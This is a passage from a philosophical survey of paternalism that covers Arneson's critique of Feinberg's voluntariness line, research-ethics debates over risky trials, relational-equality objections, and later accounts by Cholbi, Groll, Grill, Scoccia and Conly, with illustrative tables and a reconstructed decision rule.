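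A welfarist could still accept the duty as a useful rule, on the ground that people live better in a society that teaches its children to value their lives. Arneson does not rule this out, since he says his doctrine can be interpreted within different ethical frameworks. On this view, the argument from consequences would justify the duty, and the duty would be a way of teaching that argument's conclusion.

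Arneson has a tactical reason to go further. When a welfarist says that Tom would lose fifty good years, Feinberg can agree and reply that they are Tom's years to lose. A duty not to waste one's life contradicts this reply. It may therefore persuade readers who think a person's good can never outweigh her right, but who might accept that the right never included throwing her life away. Readers willing to weigh the right against the good do not need the duty. They can rely on Arneson's other argument, that infringements of a right vary in degree, since holding Tom back for a few days takes little control from him and prevents a great loss.

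### What delay can and cannot do

A soft paternalist has a good practical answer to almost every real case like Tom's, which is to make him wait. Feinberg would protect the person who intervenes from legal liability. He would allow an inquiry into voluntariness, counselling and, in some cases, confinement for a strictly limited time. Because death is irrevocable, he says, "it is better to err on the safe side". He even accepts refusing all prisoners' requests to die because, although he supposes a few are voluntary, nobody could reliably tell which.

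This would probably save Tom. A stranger who found him in distress could not know that he was competent and undeceived, and by the time anyone had confirmed it, his mood might well have lifted, as he himself expects it to.

However, the answer works only while it is unclear whether Tom's choice is voluntary enough. Suppose that by Tuesday a panel has decided that it is, and that everyone, including Tom, expects him to feel better by Friday. A soft paternalist has to release him on Tuesday, because Feinberg judges a choice by how voluntary it is when the person makes it. Keeping him until Friday because he will then be glad to be alive is hard paternalism. Yet releasing him would be absurd when three more days would save his life and leave him grateful.

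Feinberg could reply that when a life is at stake, a wish that will pass within days is not voluntary enough. This rule is sensible and would lead him to the same decision as Arneson. But a short-lived wish can still be informed, competent and uncoerced. If Feinberg counts it as nonvoluntary only because Tom will soon want something better, he is using Tom's future good to decide what counts as a voluntary choice.

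Arneson could also change the case so that Tom calmly sticks to his decision through any waiting period, and delay would then not help. But Tom would then be acting on a settled view that his life is not worth continuing instead of pouting, and Arneson could no longer appeal to what Tom will want by the end of the week.

### Edmundson's reply

The legal philosopher William Edmundson answered on Feinberg's behalf in the same issue of *Legal Theory*, in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005). He objects that Arneson's critique "downplays certain costs of hard paternalism". He grants that the secular sanctity of life fits people's intuitions about imaginary cases. But he argues that anyone who uses it to justify criminal laws against self-harm needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, which has serious drawbacks. He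 allows that these may be worth accepting, but thinks Feinberg took their size to be a powerful argument against paternalism.

The term comes from the political theorist Brian Barry. A want-regarding account of interests refers only to the wants people actually have, while an ideal-regarding account also refers to what would be best for them whatever they want, or to what they ought to want. In an earlier essay, *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains why he prefers the want-regarding account. He imagines a man who is cold-hearted, mean and vulgar, but clever enough to prosper and perfectly content. Defenders of the ideal-regarding account say that his bad character harms him. Feinberg agrees that it would be a good thing if the man improved, but denies that it would be good *for him* unless he wanted to be better. Others would not change places with him, but that is because they already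 want to be good.

In the original version of Tom's case, Arneson does not need an ideal-regarding account. Feinberg thinks that a desire must be fairly deep and stable to create an interest, and he counts continued life among a person's welfare interests. Tom's wish to die is a desire of the moment, and he knows that he will soon have other plans. So even on Feinberg's account, his death would very probably be a serious harm to him. Feinberg denies only that such a harm is a reason for a criminal law when the person has accepted it.

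If the Tom who never changes his mind also has no lasting wants that a longer life could satisfy, his death does him little or no harm on a want-regarding account. To say that he would lose something, Arneson has to say that a worthwhile life would be good for him whether or not he wants it. Arneson already believed this about wellbeing on other grounds, as his example of Samantha's poem shows. But it is a new commitment for anyone who accepted the version of his argument from fairness that relies only on mistakes people would recognise themselves.

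One conceptual drawback of Arneson's view is that it may blur the distinction between being a good person and being well off. Feinberg thought this distinction important because people who treat every virtue as a benefit may come to believe that being well off is all that matters. Arneson can mostly avoid this problem, because he can hold that some achievements benefit people who do not value them without holding that every good quality benefits the person who has it.

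The political drawback is greater, because officials would have to judge people's lives by standards that those people reject. They would also have no obvious reason to intervene only in suicides, since someone can waste a life by living it badly. Feinberg's man who counts blades of grass on courthouse lawns may be healthy and content while benefiting nobody. If it would be in his interest to live differently, the state has a reason to make him stop.

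Arneson can answer that coercion would seldom help an eccentric. Nobody can be forced to write a good poem or make a friend, whereas a man who is stopped from killing himself can still do something with his life. This is a good reason to think the state should usually leave eccentrics alone. But Feinberg wanted to say that the state has no reason to interfere with them in the first place, and Arneson has to give up that claim.

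Arneson could avoid the drawback Edmundson describes by saying that Tom's suicide would be wrong even if it were no loss to Tom. Feinberg would then classify a law against it as legal moralism, which forbids conduct because it is immoral rather than harmful, and Arneson would no longer be defending paternalism. To remain a paternalist, he can justify keeping Tom until Friday by appealing to what Tom will soon want. He has to accept the drawback only if he also wants to overrule a calm and permanent decision.

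## Replies to the fairness argument, 2009 to 2015

Suppose researchers want to test a tuberculosis vaccine by giving it to healthy adults and then infecting them. The volunteers know the risks, expect no medical benefit and still want to take part. If an ethics committee rejects the trial because it considers the trial too dangerous for them, it is practising hard paternalism. Miller and Wertheimer (2007), in *Facing up to Paternalism in Research Ethics*, argue that paternalism pervades the regulation of research and that bioethicists have failed to understand this. They suggest that regulators may need to reconsider some of the research they now prohibit.

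In *Paternalism and fairness in clinical research* (2009), the bioethicist Lynn Jansen and the philosopher Steven Wall admit that research ethics is paternalistic and defend that paternalism with a version of Arneson's argument from fairness.

### The case for limiting risk in research

Jansen and Wall would restrict a therapeutic trial, in which the treatment might help the patients who volunteer, if its risks are out of proportion to its likely benefits. They would restrict a non-therapeutic trial, like the one for the tuberculosis vaccine, if it imposes more than minimal risk (roughly the risks of everyday life), because it offers volunteers no such benefit.

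Their argument then mostly follows Arneson's in holding that strict limits protect bad choosers, while loose ones suit good choosers. They count both trusting authority too much and being too independent-minded as ways of choosing badly. They conclude that fairness requires regulators to compare how different rules would affect the welfare of potential volunteers.

The argument fits medical research rather well. The facts are technical, and the person explaining them is often a doctor, whom patients are used to trusting. A volunteer may understand every sentence of the consent form and still decide badly, so better information will not protect everyone.

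If joining a trial were a basic liberty, like practising a religion, fairness could not justify the limits so easily. Few people would restrict worship because some worshippers choose their religion badly. Jansen and Wall therefore also argue that nobody has a basic right to take part in clinical research. They claim only that some paternalistic protections are permissible and do not defend any particular set.

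### Altruistic volunteers

Edwards and Wilson (2012), in *Hard Paternalism, Fairness and Clinical Research*, object that the idea of a poor decision-maker is much more problematic than Jansen and Wall allow. Someone may judge the risks of a dangerous trial well and still join it to help other people. If regulators infer bad judgement whenever someone accepts a large risk for no benefit to herself, they will count every such altruist as a poor decision-maker.

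Doctors once made this mistake about people who offered a kidney to a stranger. According to *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, such donations were off limits until the 1960s, ostensibly for the donors' sake, because people feared that the donors were pathological or deranged. Many people have since shown that they are willing to take the risk, and they have saved thousands of lives. Some doctors still overrule donors for their own good. *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy* cites interviews in which transplant doctors said they turned away less than ideal donors because they felt responsible for the donors' long-term health.

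Jansen and Wall anticipated the objection and gave two answers. The first, a practical one, is that a regulator has to write one rule for everybody, and any rule strict enough to protect bad choosers will also stop some altruists. Edwards and Wilson reply that regulators may be able to find out what a potential volunteer values, in which case they need not ban the trial for everyone. This reply is stronger for trials than for the hikers' red jackets, because researchers already have to meet and examine each volunteer. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* quotes the philosopher Robert Steel, who thinks that even a trial with a terrible balance of risk and benefit can treat people acceptably if its goals and its selection of volunteers are sensitive enough to their values.

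But an interview about values would not solve the whole problem, because altruists can also choose badly. A generous young man may sincerely want to help tuberculosis patients and still dismiss the risk of permanent lung damage because he cannot imagine being ill. The researchers would also have to test his judgement, which is harder than testing his motives.

The second answer is that some risks are wrong to accept even for other people's sake. Jansen and Wall say that each person "has a duty to respect herself", and that the law may give effect to this duty by limiting research risks. Voigt remarks that they do not fully defend this controversial claim. It also has little to do with fairness, because if a clear-headed altruist would wrong herself by joining the trial, that is a reason to stop her whether or not bad choosers exist. Arneson's own duty not to waste one's life would not support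 this answer either, because what a person owes herself under it depends on how much good she does for others, and an altruist in a valuable trial may be doing a great deal.

Edwards and Wilson make two further objections. They think the liberty to join some trials outweighs a more equal distribution of welfare, and they warn that banning trials with apparently poor odds would have unwelcome consequences for clinical research as a whole. Early trials, which test whether a drug is safe enough to study further, illustrate the second objection. They often offer volunteers little or no benefit, but later patients cannot benefit from a drug that nobody has tested.

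In *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* (2018), Jansen and Wall maintained that neither the need for early trials nor the existence of altruists defeats their case. By then they described the case as presumptive, meaning that it supports a limit on risk unless something outweighs it. This makes the case easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how much valuable research the limit should allow.

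### Which inequalities are unfair

According to Voigt, the fairness argument supports a restriction only if the inequality that the restriction prevents is unfair, since preventing a fair inequality does not make the distribution any fairer.

Jansen and Wall argue that a restriction can be fair even if bad choosers are responsible for their choices. They imagine a society that permits gambling houses knowing that gambling will ruin many of its members. Because the society is responsible for creating the opportunity, they say, the ruined gamblers can complain of unfairness even if they are at least partly to blame. Voigt answers that if the gamblers are responsible in the sense that matters for fairness, the society merely gave them an opportunity to gamble, and the resulting inequality is fair. She prefers Arneson's reply that people are largely not responsible for how well they choose.

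Still, a society that knowingly lets its members ruin themselves seems to have done something wrong even if they share the blame. Arneson's later view can explain why. On that view, fault reduces the value of preventing a loss but doesn't eliminate it, so the society has some reason to protect even the gamblers who are at fault. Jansen and Wall's example therefore supports giving priority to the worse off more than it supports equality.

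### Who is better off

The argument also depends on a measure of wellbeing, since a restriction helps bad choosers only if it makes them better off. Voigt shows that the choice of measure matters for altruists. If an altruist takes pleasure in having helped, or if acting generously is good for her in itself, joining a risky trial may make her life better, and a rule that stops her would then make her worse off.

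Voigt also suggests that some people are more generous than others through luck, and give up more of their own good as a result. Their losses are not obviously fair just because they chose them. This supports compensating altruists better than it supports stopping them. A volunteer who develops tuberculosis in a trial could reasonably expect free treatment and a pension from the society she helped. She would have much less reason to be grateful if it had kept her out of the trial.

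A broader difficulty is that an option may not be bad for everybody. Some women continue a high-risk pregnancy because having a biological child matters very much to them. A rule against taking such a risk would protect some people but deprive others of what they most want. Voigt treats this as a limit on turning the argument into policy, not as a flaw in the theory. Voigt is right, but the limit is serious because the argument was supposed to help choose policies.

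### Taxes, bans and information that doctors withhold

Arneson wrote as if paternalists remove bad options, but most real policies make them more expensive. Voigt points out that this can distribute the gains and losses quite differently. Her main example is tobacco. Supporters of cigarette taxes often say that poor smokers respond most to the price, so the tax improves health most where it is worst. But wealthier people are often better placed to change their habits. If they quit while poor smokers carry on, the poor smokers pay the tax and get none of the health benefits.

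Some invented figures show the difference. A wealthy smoker has a wellbeing of 80 and a poor smoker has 50. Either would gain 5 by quitting. The tax lowers the poor smoker's wellbeing by 3 if he keeps smoking, while the wealthy smoker would hardly notice it.

| Policy and response | Wealthy smoker | Poor smoker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Tax, and only the wealthy smoker quits | 85 | 47 | 38 |
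| Tax, and only the poor smoker quits | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Ban, and both quit | 85 | 55 | 30 |

Supporters hope the tax will narrow the gap, but Voigt fears it will leave the poor smoker worse off than before. In that case, she suggests, a complete ban may be better for equality. This reverses Feinberg's ranking, since he allowed the state to discourage smoking with a tax but not to ban it for the smoker's own good.

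The ban has this advantage only if it stops people from smoking. Voigt herself notes that seat belt laws leave people able to drive unbelted but fine them for it. A tobacco ban that people could evade would work in much the same way, and a poor smoker who bought illegal cigarettes might pay more than he would have paid in tax. A tax, unlike a ban, would also raise revenue that a government could spend on helping poor smokers quit.

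A related problem is that a doctor who withholds information to spare a patient is acting paternalistically. The public health system won't pay for some legal, effective drugs, so a patient who wants one has to buy it at a high price. Voigt cites a 2005 study of Australian cancer doctors, whose most common worries about mentioning such drugs were that doing so would cause distress and that the patient probably couldn't afford the drug.

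Here the benefit of the interference depends on the patient's money as well as her judgement. A wealthy patient can easily afford the drug, so silence about it deprives her of a treatment and protects her from very little. A poor patient might sell her house for a few extra weeks of life, so she has more to lose from knowing about the drug, even if she is the better chooser.

The same is true of paid research. Voigt quotes a 2008 article by Carl Elliott and Roberto Abadie, who report that some early trials pay better than a minimum-wage job and that many poor people in the United States have come to rely on them for income. Some of these volunteers may be choosing prudently among poor options. Banning the trial would protect them from the risk, but it would take away their income and leave them poor. Whether a ban helps the worse off therefore depends on what the volunteers would do instead.

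### The objection from relational equality

Relational equality is equality in how people treat and regard one another, not in what they have. Elizabeth Anderson, a leading defender of this ideal, argued in "What is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that luck egalitarianism expresses contempt for the people it is meant to help, because it bases their claims on the inferiority of their lives, talents or personal qualities. She added that luck egalitarians can avoid abandoning people who are at fault for their losses "only at the cost of paternalism". Arneson's argument is open to both complaints, since it would restrict the reckless hiker because he is worse than other people at running his life.

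The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account of paternalism explains why this might be disrespectful. On her account, one person acts paternalistically towards another when she substitutes her judgement or agency for the other's, in a matter that is properly the other's to control, because she thinks hers is likely to be better. Shiffrin thinks this fails to respect the other person's ability to judge and act, or her authority over her own affairs.

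Carl Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives an example that involves no coercion. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm doubts that he can. Every morning for the first week, Malcolm buys all the packets of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may well help him quit, but he treats Angus like a child because he acts without talking to him.

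Shiffrin's account is broader than the definition of paternalism used so far, because the paternalist need not be acting for the other person's good. In one of her cases, an audience member at a philosophy talk is asking an important question badly, and a colleague interrupts and asks it properly. Fox thinks it odd to call this paternalism if the colleague only wants to hear the answer. But the objection to Arneson does not depend on the broader definition, since laws that restrict bad choosers for their own good count as paternalistic under both definitions.

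Voigt thinks Arneson's argument is especially vulnerable to Shiffrin's objection because it divides people into better and worse choosers. Thaler and Sunstein's defense of nudges relies on biases that affect nearly everyone at some time. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends outright coercion on similar grounds, arguing that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals. A law based on errors that everybody makes need not rank anyone below anyone else. Arneson cannot rely only on such errors, because his argument requires some people to choose systematically worse than others. If everyone chose equally badly, paternalism might still do a lot of good, but it would not correct an unfair advantage held by good choosers.

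Jansen and Wall reply that a general rule insults nobody in particular. A limit on research risk applies to every potential volunteer and implies, at most, that "some (unspecified) members" of that population lack good judgement. Jansen and Wall think nearly everyone would agree with that.

Voigt finds this reply incomplete because the rule affects people differently. The prudent hiker was going to wear her red jacket anyway, so the law changes nothing for her, but the reckless one has to change his clothes. If the legislature has explained that the law protects bad choosers, he can easily work out that he is supposed to be one. A volunteer whom the rules exclude from the tuberculosis trial is in a similar position, and if she is an altruist who judged the risks correctly, the implied criticism is also false.

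The altruist's case makes it hard for Jansen and Wall to meet both objections at once. A general rule avoids singling out bad choosers, but it also excludes altruists. Researchers could admit the altruists by screening volunteers individually, as Edwards and Wilson's reply suggests they might. But they would then have to tell some volunteers that they had failed a test of judgement, which is the insult the general rule was meant to avoid.

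Fox distinguishes the respect owed to everyone as a moral agent from the esteem people earn by being good at something. Someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does not wrong her. Similarly, nobody has a moral claim to be thought a good chooser. If this is right, Arneson's premise that some people choose badly is not itself an insult. The insult, if there is one, lies in taking a decision away from someone entitled to make it, and a paternalist who believes that everybody is irrational does this too. So dividing people into good and bad choosers may make a restriction more unpleasant to live under without making it more disrespectful.

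Fox adds that acting out of concern for someone softens the insult, because it acknowledges that she matters. This applies to a doctor who turns away a volunteer he is worried about, but less clearly to a regulator who only wants a more equal distribution. Fox says that an impartial utilitarian could interfere in a person's life to increase her happiness without caring about her as an individual, and the same could be true of an impartial egalitarian. Jansen and Wall stress that their argument is impersonal, which makes the rule less directed at particular people but may also mean that it shows them less concern.

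A supporter of the restriction could try to account for the insult by subtracting the distress it causes from the calculation of wellbeing. Voigt rejects this as a complete answer. People who care about relational equality object to treating someone as an inferior even if she never notices or minds. They still have some reason to care about distribution, since large inequalities tend to damage relations between people. A gambler who has lost everything and depends on his brother for rent is unlikely to feel like his brother's equal.

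### The weight of the argument

Voigt concludes that the fairness argument adds an often neglected consideration but does not defeat antipaternalism by itself. She thinks distributive and relational equality conflict here, and she sees no obvious way to resolve that conflict. Her conclusion is reasonable for the argument in general, but the argument's weight varies a good deal between cases.

A dangerous trial that is unlikely to teach anyone anything is a poor choice for altruists as well as for bad choosers, so banning it does altruists little harm. Soft paternalists can already protect volunteers who wrongly believe the trial will be useful. Fairness gives a further reason to protect those who know it is useless and join anyway, for instance because they are rash and like the money. The tuberculosis trial is different if it could lead to a vaccine that saves many lives. Altruists then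 have a good reason to volunteer, and stopping them would also harm the patients they want to help. Fairness to bad choosers is still a reason to limit risk, but it is more likely to justify careful screening and generous compensation than a ban.

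## Later defences and criticisms of the voluntariness line, 2010 to 2026

A hiker who leaves her red jacket in the car during hunting season may know that hunters are out, or she may have the dates of the season wrong. A bullet would do the same damage either way, but a soft paternalist would stop her only if she had the dates wrong. Arneson thought Feinberg had no good explanation of why this difference should matter so much, and later writers have supplied parts of one.

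### Cholbi on interference with rational powers

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, starts from the idea that paternalists do wrong by putting their own judgement in place of somebody else's. He thinks this can happen at three points, because choosing takes three abilities: seeing some options as worth considering (which Cholbi calls the power of recognition), selecting among them (discrimination), and carrying out the choice (satisfaction).

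He illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him from thinking about alcohol at all, by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and driving away friends who drink. She could exaggerate the dangers, so that he thinks about drinking and decides against it. Or, if her son has already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him to a bar. She deceives him in every version, so deception can't explain why some versions seem worse than others.

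Cholbi thinks the censorship is worst and the lie about the phone call least bad, because whoever controls which options the son notices also controls what he can choose and carry out. The mother who hides the phone call is at least helping him with his own plan. She doubts his willpower, whereas the mother who censors doubts that he can even be trusted to think about the subject. Cholbi makes this comparison only for a given goal, since people may well mind being kept from church more than interference with their choice of pasta.

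This ranking explains why hard paternalism is generally worse than soft paternalism. If a hiker has the dates wrong, a ranger who stops her is helping her get what she wants, which is to come home safely from her walk. If he stops her when she knows the dates, he is overruling her judgement about what is worth the risk.

The explanation doesn't fit every case neatly. Cholbi says that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert interferes only with her power of satisfaction. A ranger who holds an informed hiker by the arm is a hard paternalist, yet he seems to do the same, since he leaves her opinion of the jacket alone and just stops her from acting on it. Cholbi could answer that what matters is the mistrust an act shows. The hiker knows the facts and is capable of walking into the woods, so the ranger can only be mistrusting her judgement about what is worth doing.

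Cholbi also answers people who think human reasoning is too unreliable to deserve this respect. He argues that anyone who can reason well can also reason badly, so people who respect only the successes do not respect the ability at all. He borrows from the philosopher Ian Carter the idea that, once someone is minimally competent, others should mostly refrain from judging how well she thinks and should disregard the evidence about it.

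Carter's advice is attractive, but it supports Feinberg less than one might expect, because Carter's minimum is low and, unlike Feinberg's standard, does not rise with the danger. Someone who followed it might prefer a simple test of competence with no further questions.

Cholbi describes paternalism as presumptively wrong but accepts that a large enough benefit can justify overriding a voluntary choice, even when this interferes with the most fundamental power. So he can explain why the ranger needs a better reason to stop the informed hiker, but not why saving her life could never be good enough.

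### Groll on a will that settles the matter

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob has had a stroke. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions.

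Bob's doctor should respect his refusal of the operation. If the person who makes decisions for Carl also refuses it, because forcing it on a man so opposed to it would do him more harm than good, then both patients get their way because they want it. But Carl's wish is one consideration among others about what is good for him, and it happens to outweigh the rest. Bob's refusal ends the doctor's inquiry into whether the operation would be good for him, so the doctor doesn't weigh it against other considerations. Groll calls a will like Carl's "substantially decisive" and a will like Bob's "structurally decisive".

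A doctor can therefore disrespect Bob even while doing what he wants. If she tells him that she has weighed everything up and decided against surgery because he dislikes the idea, he can fairly complain that the decision was not hers to make.

Groll's distinction, unlike Cholbi's ranking, makes the size of the benefit irrelevant. If Bob's refusal removes his own good from the doctor's decision, it makes no difference whether the operation would give him another month or another forty years. In *Paternalism and Exclusion*, Van Oosterum calls this the exclusionary strategy and names Groll, David Enoch and Parry as explicit defenders of it. Van Oosterum also notes that exclusion can concern either motives or justifications. Under a rule about motives, the ranger must not act for the hiker's sake, while under a rule about justifications, her safety cannot help to justify stopping her, whatever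 his motive. Feinberg needs the rule about justifications, because he is asking what counts as a good reason for a law.

A competent person's will might have this power because she has a right to decide matters that concern her own good. Groll doubts that this explanation is complete, because of a comparison between two employers who ban trans fats from the company cafeteria. Eleanor imposes the ban for her employees' good, although all of them opposed it in a survey. Zella imposes it after her employees petition her and convince her that it would be good for them. Only Eleanor seems to have done anything wrong, yet Zella also fails to treat her employees' will as structurally decisive, because she treats their wishes as strong evidence about their good, not as an order.

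Groll suggests that the wrong lies in setting aside a competent person's will partly because one expects her to judge badly. Eleanor does this, but Zella does not. Sometimes, though, people are about to judge badly, and Groll admits that it is hard to say why intervention would be wrong then. Arneson pressed the same question on Feinberg. Groll says that answering it would take an account of what is valuable about autonomy, which he leaves for later.

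Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, discusses the case of Fatima, who ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. Suppose a friend hides her keys on the night of a concert. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, attributes to Groll the view that hard paternalism always violates a competent adult's right to be the only one who acts solely for her own good, and argues against it.

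Taken literally, such a right would seem to forbid surprise presents, though Groll had already suggested in 2012 that givers rely on a tacit permission, which the recipient can withdraw. Arneson's objection to personal sovereignty is the larger difficulty. Anyone who thinks the friend was right to hide the keys has a reason to doubt that Fatima has a right this strong.

### The sliding scale as a rule about errors

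Groll's distinction supports Feinberg's voluntariness line but not his sliding scale. Grill observes that Feinberg requires a higher standard of voluntariness for more dangerous choices, so a person's own good can override her liberty "in this roundabout way". A soft paternalist has to explain how danger can affect the standard without counting against a voluntary choice.

The following argument is a reconstruction, and the formulas are not Feinberg's. It builds on a remark of his, quoted by Grill, that the aim is to spare people harm "that they have not truly chosen to suffer". Suppose a choice is either voluntary or not, and the ranger doesn't know which. He can make two mistakes. He can let the hiker walk into a danger she didn't choose, or he can stop her when the choice was really hers. Let

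- *p* be the chance that her choice is not voluntary,
- *H* be the harm that stopping her would prevent, and
- *W* be the wrong of overriding a voluntary choice.

If the ranger lets her go, the expected loss is *pH*, because a soft paternalist counts only harm that the hiker did not choose. If he stops her, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. He should therefore stop her when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *H*).

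A welfarist can also care about overriding people's choices, perhaps because autonomy is part of a good life. But he counts the harm whether or not the hiker chose it, so he stops her when *H* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. With *W* fixed at 10, the two rules give these results:

| Harm prevented (*H*) | Soft paternalist interferes if *p* is above | Welfarist interferes if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
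| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.10 | No minimum: he interferes even at *p* = 0 |
| 990 | 0.01 | No minimum: he interferes even at *p* = 0 |

If getting soaked counts as 10, the soft paternalist lets the hiker leave her raincoat behind unless her choice is more likely than not to be involuntary. If the danger from the hunters counts as 990, the soft paternalist stops her from leaving the jacket behind if the chance that her choice is involuntary is more than one in a hundred. The standard rises with the danger, as Feinberg wanted, only because mistakenly allowing an involuntary choice would do more harm. When *p* is 0, there is no unchosen harm to prevent, so the soft paternalist never interferes, however large *H* is.

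The soft paternalist and the welfarist in the table agree about how bad the hiker's death would be, how wrong it is to override her and how likely she is to be confused. Their rules differ only in that the welfarist's includes the term (1 − *p*)*H*, the harm she might suffer through a voluntary choice, which the soft paternalist's leaves out.

The weight given to voluntarily chosen harm has to be zero. Suppose someone counts such harm at 2 per cent of its normal weight. At *p* = 0 and *H* = 990, the harm still comes to 19.8, which is more than 10, so he will override a choice that he knows to be voluntary.

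The soft paternalist also cannot get the same result by saying that overriding a voluntary choice is immensely wrong. If this wrong, *W*, were infinite, he could never stop anyone unless he was certain that her choice was not voluntary. But he does stop people when he only doubts that their choices are voluntary, so he accepts some risk of committing this wrong in order to prevent harm. His refusal to interfere when a choice is certainly voluntary (*p* = 0) must therefore come from excluding the harm, not from outweighing it. The best defence of Feinberg adds Groll's idea that a voluntary choice removes the person's own good from consideration. The seriousness of errors then explains how sure others must be that her choice is voluntary.

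The combination also explains why Feinberg was willing to delay people. Holding the hiker for five minutes to question her is a much smaller wrong than keeping her out of the woods for the season. If *W* is 0.1 for the short delay, a chance of about one in ten thousand that she is confused is enough to justify it.

One remaining problem is that the rule treats voluntariness as all or nothing, whereas Feinberg thought it came in degrees, so somebody still has to decide how voluntary a choice must be to count as voluntary. The rule's standard is also very hard to meet for the gravest risks, because few people could convince a stranger that there is less than one chance in a hundred that they are misinformed, upset or under pressure. Soft paternalists would therefore stop most people from taking these risks, and would disagree with welfarists mainly about the few whose choices are undoubtedly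 voluntary.

The rule raises a further problem when applied to laws. It justifies a clothing requirement once more than one in a hundred hikers have never thought about the hunters. But the informed hikers then bear a burden for the sake of strangers, whereas the ranger at the trailhead risks one woman's liberty to protect that same woman's life.

### Grill on harm that stops counting

Grill's 2010 article criticises invalidation, his term for counting chosen harm as nothing. He distinguishes it from the more familiar idea that liberty is more important than safety. Antipaternalists typically hold that a woman's liberty cancels her own safety as a reason to restrict her, that the safety of a passer-by can outweigh her liberty, and that her safety can outweigh the passer-by's when a rescuer has to choose between them. No ranking of liberty and safety produces this pattern. Antipaternalists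 give the harm to her no weight in deciding whether to restrict her for her own sake, though they can give it great weight in other decisions.

The rule about errors answers part of Grill's complaint about sudden jumps at the threshold. The two expected losses are equal at the threshold, so an official who is slightly wrong about *p* does little damage, which is how Grill thinks a sensible threshold should work.

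The rule can also accommodate his comparison of Russian roulette and a considered suicide. If the suicide is five times as likely to kill, but overriding it is also five times as wrong, *W* and *H* rise by the same factor and the threshold does not change.

But uncertainty only hides the sudden jump, which returns as soon as the ranger knows all the facts. The full 990 is then a reason to stop the hiker if her choice is slightly below whatever degree of voluntariness counts as a yes, but none of it is if her choice is slightly above.

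Grill raises another difficulty, using the case of people who want to die for a cause. Someone may agree that her survival would be good for her and still plan to kill herself for her family's honour or the independence of Tibet. A rescuer who stops her for her own good need not claim to know better than she does what is good for her, since they disagree only about the value of the cause. Cholbi could still object that the rescuer mistrusts her judgement about the cause, but it is harder to accuse him of imposing his own idea of her good.

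Grill cites Arneson's objection to the voluntariness line and agrees with it, but he doesn't rely on Arneson's views about bad choosers or about what makes a life go well. A reader can therefore reject those views and still accept Grill's conclusion.

### Scoccia and Conly

Some antipaternalists would say there is no harm to the chooser that needs excluding from consideration, because a competent and informed adult is always the best judge of her own interests. *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (Scoccia 2013) identifies this as one form of principled antipaternalism. If it were true, *H* would be zero whenever a choice was voluntary, and the soft paternalist and the welfarist would never disagree. Grill likewise says that antipaternalism would then be redundant, but he finds the best-judge claim incredible.

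Scoccia defends a limited hard paternalism. In a review of the collection containing the chapter, Edward Erwin (2013) reports that Scoccia challenges Feinberg's arguments for an absolute right to autonomy and concludes that the right is not absolute. This is his clearest agreement with Arneson, who compared slight infringements with enormous harms. The right can still be strong. Someone could set *W* at 500 and let the climber go up her mountain, but still make the hiker wear red.

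William Glod replied to Scoccia and Gerald Dworkin in *Against Two Modest Conceptions of Hard Paternalism* (2013). He reads both as seeking reasons that people with different values could all accept, unlike paternalists who appeal to religion or to an ideal of human excellence. He objects that coercion must still be justifiable to the person coerced, given her reasonable commitments, because otherwise it replaces her reasons with somebody else's and risks being authoritarian.

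That is a fair demand, but it depends on which commitments are reasonable. Glod can protect Arneson's young hikers only if a taste for flamboyant risks counts as one. Dworkin's 1972 test had the same difficulty.

Sarah Conly's argument from widespread irrationality in *Against Autonomy* is more sweeping, since she concludes that autonomy isn't worth the harm it does people. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, places her among the "coercive paternalists", who think that nudges often do little good and question why anyone who has studied human error would stop there. In his account of her test, which he admits is simplified, a paternalistic measure is acceptable, and may even be mandatory, if its benefits outweigh its costs.

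Conly's evidence weakens soft paternalism less than her conclusion suggests. Unrealistic optimism is a mistake about the facts, and a smoker who thinks he will escape cancer may not be choosing the risk he actually runs. A soft paternalist can treat such findings as a reason to raise *p*. If three smokers in ten are mistaken and *W* is still 10, he could support a ban that prevented a harm of more than about 23 per smoker. That would be a large concession in practice, but he would be making it only to protect the three who are mistaken.

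Conly disagrees with him about the seven, whom she would also restrict for their own good if the benefits were large enough. Like Arneson, she thinks results can justify overriding a voluntary choice. But unlike Arneson's argument from fairness, her case doesn't need a division between good and bad choosers, and she seems to value autonomy less than he does.

Antipaternalists have questioned her facts as well as her values, and Sunstein lists several of their replies. They argue that an apparent bias may be a taste, as when people eat brownies because they like them. They also argue that officials make mistakes and have motives of their own, and that people learn from their errors. The state could also teach people statistics or finance instead of restricting them. Sunstein prefers nudges that leave people better off by their own standards, though he accepts seat belt laws and would consider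 other mandates if the evidence were very strong.

He adds that some people would rather not make certain choices, and that respecting this preference is not paternalistic. An employee who is bored by pensions may be glad to have her employer choose a savings plan. Choosing for her involves hardly any wrong to weigh against the plan's benefits. But her preference does not justify imposing the plan on a colleague who wants to choose for himself.

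### Hanna on ignorance and impairment

Jason Hanna attacks the distinction between hard and soft paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). According to Andrew Cohen's review, Hanna holds that advancing a person's interests is always a valid reason for intervening, and that intervention is permissible if it is best for her overall and wrongs no third party. Hanna excludes some interests, such as a sadist's interest in cruelty. Separate chapters criticise the exceptions that soft paternalists make for ignorance and for impairment.

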